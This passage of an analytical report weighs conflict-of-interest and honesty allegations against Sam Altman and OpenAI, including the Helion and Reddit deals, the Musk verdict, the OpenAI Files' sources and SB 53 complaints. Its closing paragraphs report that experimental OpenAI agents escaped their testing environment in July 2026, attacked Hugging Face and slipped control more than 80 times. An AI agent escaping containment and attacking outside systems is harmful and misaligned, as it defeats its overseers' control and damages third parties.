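| Retro Biosciences | $258 million | Research partnership |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million | Computing contract worth more than $10 billion |
| Reddit | None; worth over $600 million when it went public in 2024 | Data deal worth $200 million |

Reuters listed the other four as Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio. The court's list included four of the six companies named in the Files, but not Rain AI or Rewind AI. The watchdogs had estimated Altman's entire net worth at $1.6 billion, less than the court's figure for these holdings alone.

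Helion is the most serious case. Altman chaired its board from 2015 and invested $375 million in it in 2021. He testified that he suggested a partnership with Helion to OpenAI's directors in late 2022 and vouched for the deal. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, but under questioning he explained that this covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". A recusal limited to approval can satisfy the tax rules, which concern who approves a deal and at what price, but it is a narrower safeguard than most people would understand by "recused".

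OpenAI had not bought any power from Helion by the time Altman testified. No company has shown that fusion can produce electricity commercially, so directors would have few comparable prices to rely on. One is the price in Helion's contract to supply Microsoft from 2028.

Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous one, according to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026). Some employees reportedly stayed out of the Slack channel about the proposal because they worried their messages might end up in court. OpenAI turned down the investment but took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, as summarized in Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Fifty gigawatts is about the output of fifty large nuclear reactors.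 Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 to let the companies explore partnerships, according to Helion.

In June, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. At that price, shares bought for $500 million at the proposed valuation would have been worth about $220 million. Helion's new valuation is only a rough guide to fair value, since private share prices depend on the terms of each round. But if the IRS had accepted it, the excess benefit would have been about $280 million. The deal never happened, so no tax could arise from it. The refusal is also some evidence that people at OpenAI could say no to Altman.

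The power agreement is harder to judge because Section 4958, which works well for inflated invoices, is poorly suited to indirect benefits. According to Shopifreaks, Helion used the agreement to attract other investors, which raised the value of Altman's stake. OpenAI may have paid little or nothing for the rights, and Helion benefited from having a famous customer.

Altman took part in negotiating the Reddit deal. He testified that the board asked him to because he knew the most about the matter, which had come out of mediation under threat of legal action. He said that other people were in the room and that the board would approve the final terms. When OpenAI announced the partnership in May 2024, it disclosed that he owned Reddit shares and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal. Both accounts can be true if Altman took part without leading. But every 10% rise in Reddit's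 share price would have been worth about $60 million to him, and the board could surely have asked him for background without having him negotiate. None of the testimony reported by GeekWire or Reuters suggests that OpenAI overpaid.

Altman has less money in Cerebras than the size of the contract suggests. His $3.2 million stake was worth about 0.2% as much as his stake in Helion. The Cerebras stake rose more than sixfold in value in the first half of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational retelling of American press reports, but that would still make it worth only about $20 million. Brockman also owns shares in Cerebras.

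The same article reported that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to "related parties". This accounting category includes Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power, so the figure does not measure self-dealing by directors.

### The House inquiry and the letter to the securities regulator

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, four days before the list appeared in court. He wanted to know whether money donated to charities was being used to inflate the value of companies in which the charities' executives held shares. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee that OpenAI's board had created to review conflicts, along with its records and every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015, by 22 May.

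The letter took its facts from press reports, so it adds no independent evidence against Altman. But its requests are well chosen, because the audit committee's minutes, which OpenAI has not published, could show what the directors knew, who was present and which prices they compared. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) reports that some of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments to judge his conflicts. Taylor's assurance that Altman has been transparent would be much more convincing if OpenAI published the minutes.

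On 12 May, ten Republican attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinize OpenAI's filings before it sells shares to the public. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes them as accusing Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they argued state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" because the funds hold pooled investments that would include OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, did not sign. The SEC declined to comment.

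The ten officials also criticized Altman's lack of OpenAI shares, which is the company's best defense. Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* quotes them as writing that, because he owns no shares, his finances have "only limited alignment" with the company's performance. The Midas Project had worried that he would receive shares. Both concerns are reasonable. A chief executive with $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI and nothing in OpenAI itself has an incentive to favor those companies in contracts. Shares would reduce that incentive, but they would count as pay from an entity the charity controls, and he would owe tax on any amount by which his total pay exceeded the value of his work.

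### What happens to a complaint at the IRS

Anyone can report a charity to the IRS on Form 13909. The IRS acknowledges the complaint, and its staff decide whether the facts justify an examination. If they open one, examiners can demand contracts, minutes and valuations. They may close the case without changes, agree on corrections with the charity, tax the insiders or revoke the charity's tax exemption.

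Revocation is the only one of these outcomes that the IRS normally makes public. Section 6103 of the tax code bars the agency from disclosing a taxpayer's information, even to the person who complained, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has dropped a complaint or is still investigating.

The journalist Wiggers (2024) recounted in *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities* that the IRS also cited section 6103 when it denied his request for OpenAI's lobbying records. He argued on appeal that the agency should release at least the parts already in public filings, but it still refused.

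Neither the IRS nor OpenAI has announced an examination in response to the Midas Project's complaint. The nonprofit was still filing as an exempt organization when Altman signed its 2024 tax return on 17 November 2025, four months after the complaint. The IRS generally has three years after a return is filed to tax an excess benefit, or six if the charity did not adequately disclose the deal. It therefore has until at least November 2028 to tax any excess benefit from the 2024 Helion and Reddit agreements.

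## Whether the watchdogs' record can be trusted

The OpenAI Files compile material from other sources, so their claims about Altman's leadership and OpenAI's safety practices are only as reliable as those sources, which range from signed contracts to remarks that a journalist heard about secondhand. Since June 2025, several of the people involved have testified under oath, and outsiders can now check much of the material. OpenAI has separately suggested that its critics may be working with Elon Musk.

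### The exit agreements

The best-documented claim concerns the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign until 2024. According to a Vox article quoted in *The OpenAI Files*, the agreements barred signers from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars.

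OpenAI did not dispute the terms. Altman wrote in May 2024 that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that it embarrassed him. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it.

Altman's signature on the documents, which the watchdogs cite, proves that he approved the power to cancel equity. It doesn't prove that he knew how the company was using that power, because chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have drafted. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was working at Anthropic by then, and his account contradicts Altman's.

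### Leike and Toner

Jan Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" was first-hand, since he had just resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

The complaint was general, but in April 2026 the New Yorker reported figures for part of it. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI's total computing power kept growing after the promise, but growth alone probably can't explain a tenfold gap in less than a year.

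Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In later video testimony for the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said the firing had no single cause but followed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

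OpenAI's main answer to Toner is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new directors hired after Altman's return. Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyers found the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings leave open whether he had been honest with the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see which accusations the lawyers tested.

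OpenAI's summary of the review said the board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not out of concern about product safety. That counts against one popular reading of the firing, which Nolan's story on the Files linked particularly to AI safety.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony

When the Files came out, readers had to take the journalist Karen Hao's word for the remarks by Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that in 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had thought the right response was "termination". His testimony supports the substance of the remarks Hao attributed to him, but doesn't confirm the exact words.

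The deposition also showed that most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the colleagues whose experiences he described, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He called the board's process "rushed" and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati was the only source for many of the incidents in the memo, although she and Sutskever look like two separate witnesses in the Files.

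The memo's account of Y Combinator is a good example, because the Files also say that senior colleagues tried to remove Altman there. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. The New Yorker also reported attempts to push Altman out of his earlier companies. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, which could be true even if colleagues there wanted him gone.

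Other parts of the memo were first-hand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a fellow researcher "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". At the trial in May 2026, he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Murati gave her own account in a video deposition that the jury saw the same month. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's internal deployment safety board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). This appears to be an episode that Sutskever described in his memo but knew about only through her. Her testimony is much better evidence than the memo, since Altman was talking to her.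 But Altman might have misunderstood the lawyers rather than lied about them. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive whose opinion was at issue, is best placed to say, and Sutskever never asked him.

Altman's general answer on the stand was, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His accusers sometimes contradict one another. Sutskever recalled that after the firing, Toner had been the director most supportive of merging OpenAI with Anthropic. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner said publicly that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support for a merger and that she had not set up the call with Anthropic.

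Where these critics worked when they first made their criticisms matters more than where they work now, though OpenAI can fairly point out that most of them, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now work for its competitors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that The New Yorker drew on memos that Amodei and Sutskever had compiled, which the magazine's reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

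| Critic | Position when first making the criticism | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Research executive at OpenAI | Runs Anthropic |
| Sutskever | Director and chief scientist of OpenAI | Runs Safe Superintelligence |
| Murati | Chief technology officer of OpenAI | Runs Thinking Machines Lab |
| Leike | Had just resigned from OpenAI | Works at Anthropic |
| Markov | Researcher at Anthropic | Not applicable |

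Of the five, only Markov was already at a competitor. Sutskever also had a strong financial reason not to harm OpenAI, because his stake in it was worth about $7 billion when he testified at trial. He thought OpenAI was probably also paying his legal fees for the deposition. But he had signed a letter supporting Altman's return in 2023, which he explained as an attempt to save the company from destruction.

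All this evidence makes it very likely that several of Altman's closest colleagues distrusted him and could explain why, but it is weaker evidence that he told any particular lie.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission and enriching themselves. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit $150 billion, and wanted both men removed. Altman denied that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity" and repeated the company's argument about raising money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

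On 18 May 2026, the jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the limit was three years. The nine jurors took less than two hours and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

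The verdict therefore settled none of the claims in the Files. It doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises or that the jury believed Toner or Murati. The jurors never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict also doesn't bind the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were not parties to the case.

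### The subpoenas and the watchdogs' funding

OpenAI used the same lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man came to Tyler Johnston's home with a subpoena on the evening of 19 August 2025. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project. OpenAI wanted all of his organization's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

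OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Six had no part in Musk's lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief, Particle News reported. OpenAI also asked for information about donors and for any messages mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who was paying for their campaigns. That was reasonable to ask, because Musk ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI over the restructuring these groups opposed, and American courts let parties to a lawsuit seek relevant documents from outsiders.

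But the subpoenas covered much more than OpenAI's explanation called for. OpenAI could have looked for a link to Musk in donor records and messages with him or his companies. It did not need every conversation between the Midas Project and a journalist or former employee, and handing those over could expose people who had spoken in confidence. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", even though he believed Musk was "certainly out to get us".

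Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork while the attorneys general were deciding on the restructuring. The timing fits his theory, but it also fits Kwon's, because the lawsuit was under way at the same time. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoena was a burden on a group with one employee, and the Midas Project had trouble getting insurance afterwards.

On the front page of the Files, the watchdogs had already denied receiving funding or help of any kind from Musk, his company xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft "or any other OpenAI competitor". Johnston repeated the denial about Musk after the subpoena. Kwon explained why OpenAI suspected a link to Musk, but those reasons are not evidence of one.

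But the front page does not list the two groups' donors. A donor could own shares in one of OpenAI's competitors without being a competitor, and the denial would still be true. The watchdogs criticized OpenAI for ignoring its directors' indirect interests, so they should have named their own donors beside the denial.

### How much the watchdogs' bias matters

The two groups are not neutral. At the launch, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused Altman of lying to the board, "self-dealing" and refusing to spend money on product safety. Sworn testimony now supports the first accusation, which Altman denies. The accusation of self-dealing goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that OpenAI overpaid a company in which he held a stake.

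A compiler's hostility matters little when readers can check the original sources. The terms of the exit agreements and Leike's written statements are the same whoever posts them. OpenAI's 2019 and 2024 promises would differ even if Musk had paid for the whole site.

Bias affects what a compiler leaves out more than the accuracy of what is quoted. The front page of The OpenAI Files quotes Sutskever's warning about Altman without mentioning that Sutskever later supported his return, and it quotes Leike without Altman's reply. Both quotations can be accurate and still make the dispute look more one-sided than it was.

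The number of critics is also hard to interpret. The watchdogs went looking for complaints, so they were bound to find some. If 3,000 people had worked at a company and 2% of them left angry, a researcher could still find 60 critics. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless Altman came back, which is evidence in his favor. However, many of them owned equity that his departure could have made less valuable.

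Repetition can also make one source look like several. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Altman about the exit agreements in the same words as the Vox passage in the Files. A reader who finds the claim in Vox, the Files and the letter has still found only one report. That report was right, but an anonymous remark can be repeated in the same way.

### The safety complaints of 2026

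The Files accused OpenAI of breaking trust rather than the law, as *NDAs, Leaks, Lies & More* (Creators AI and Aqel, 2025) puts it. With one exception, the 2026 complaints are more specific and easier to test.

The exception is the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, whose mission statement no longer includes the word "safely". Critics treated this as a sign that OpenAI cared less about safety. It is weak evidence, because the shorter wording is close to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and the agreement with California put the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of how much it cares about safety.

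In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times that year. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

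OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project had already answered this kind of defense by pointing out that the older document has no category for loss of control.

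This complaint is stronger than most in the Files because anyone can check it by comparing the framework with the reports OpenAI publishes on its models, without trusting the Midas Project or an unhappy former employee. The missing tiers do not prove a violation. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough. The financial risk is small, since three violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each would cost OpenAI $3 million.

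California has also sued OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, when experimental AI agents escaped OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed that month that its models had escaped and reached the internet. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs and then obstructed his investigation.

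Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, much as Leike did in 2024. No court has ruled on his allegations, but Bonta can demand internal records, which the watchdogs could not. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If it did, that admission is the best evidence for the watchdogs' safety complaint.
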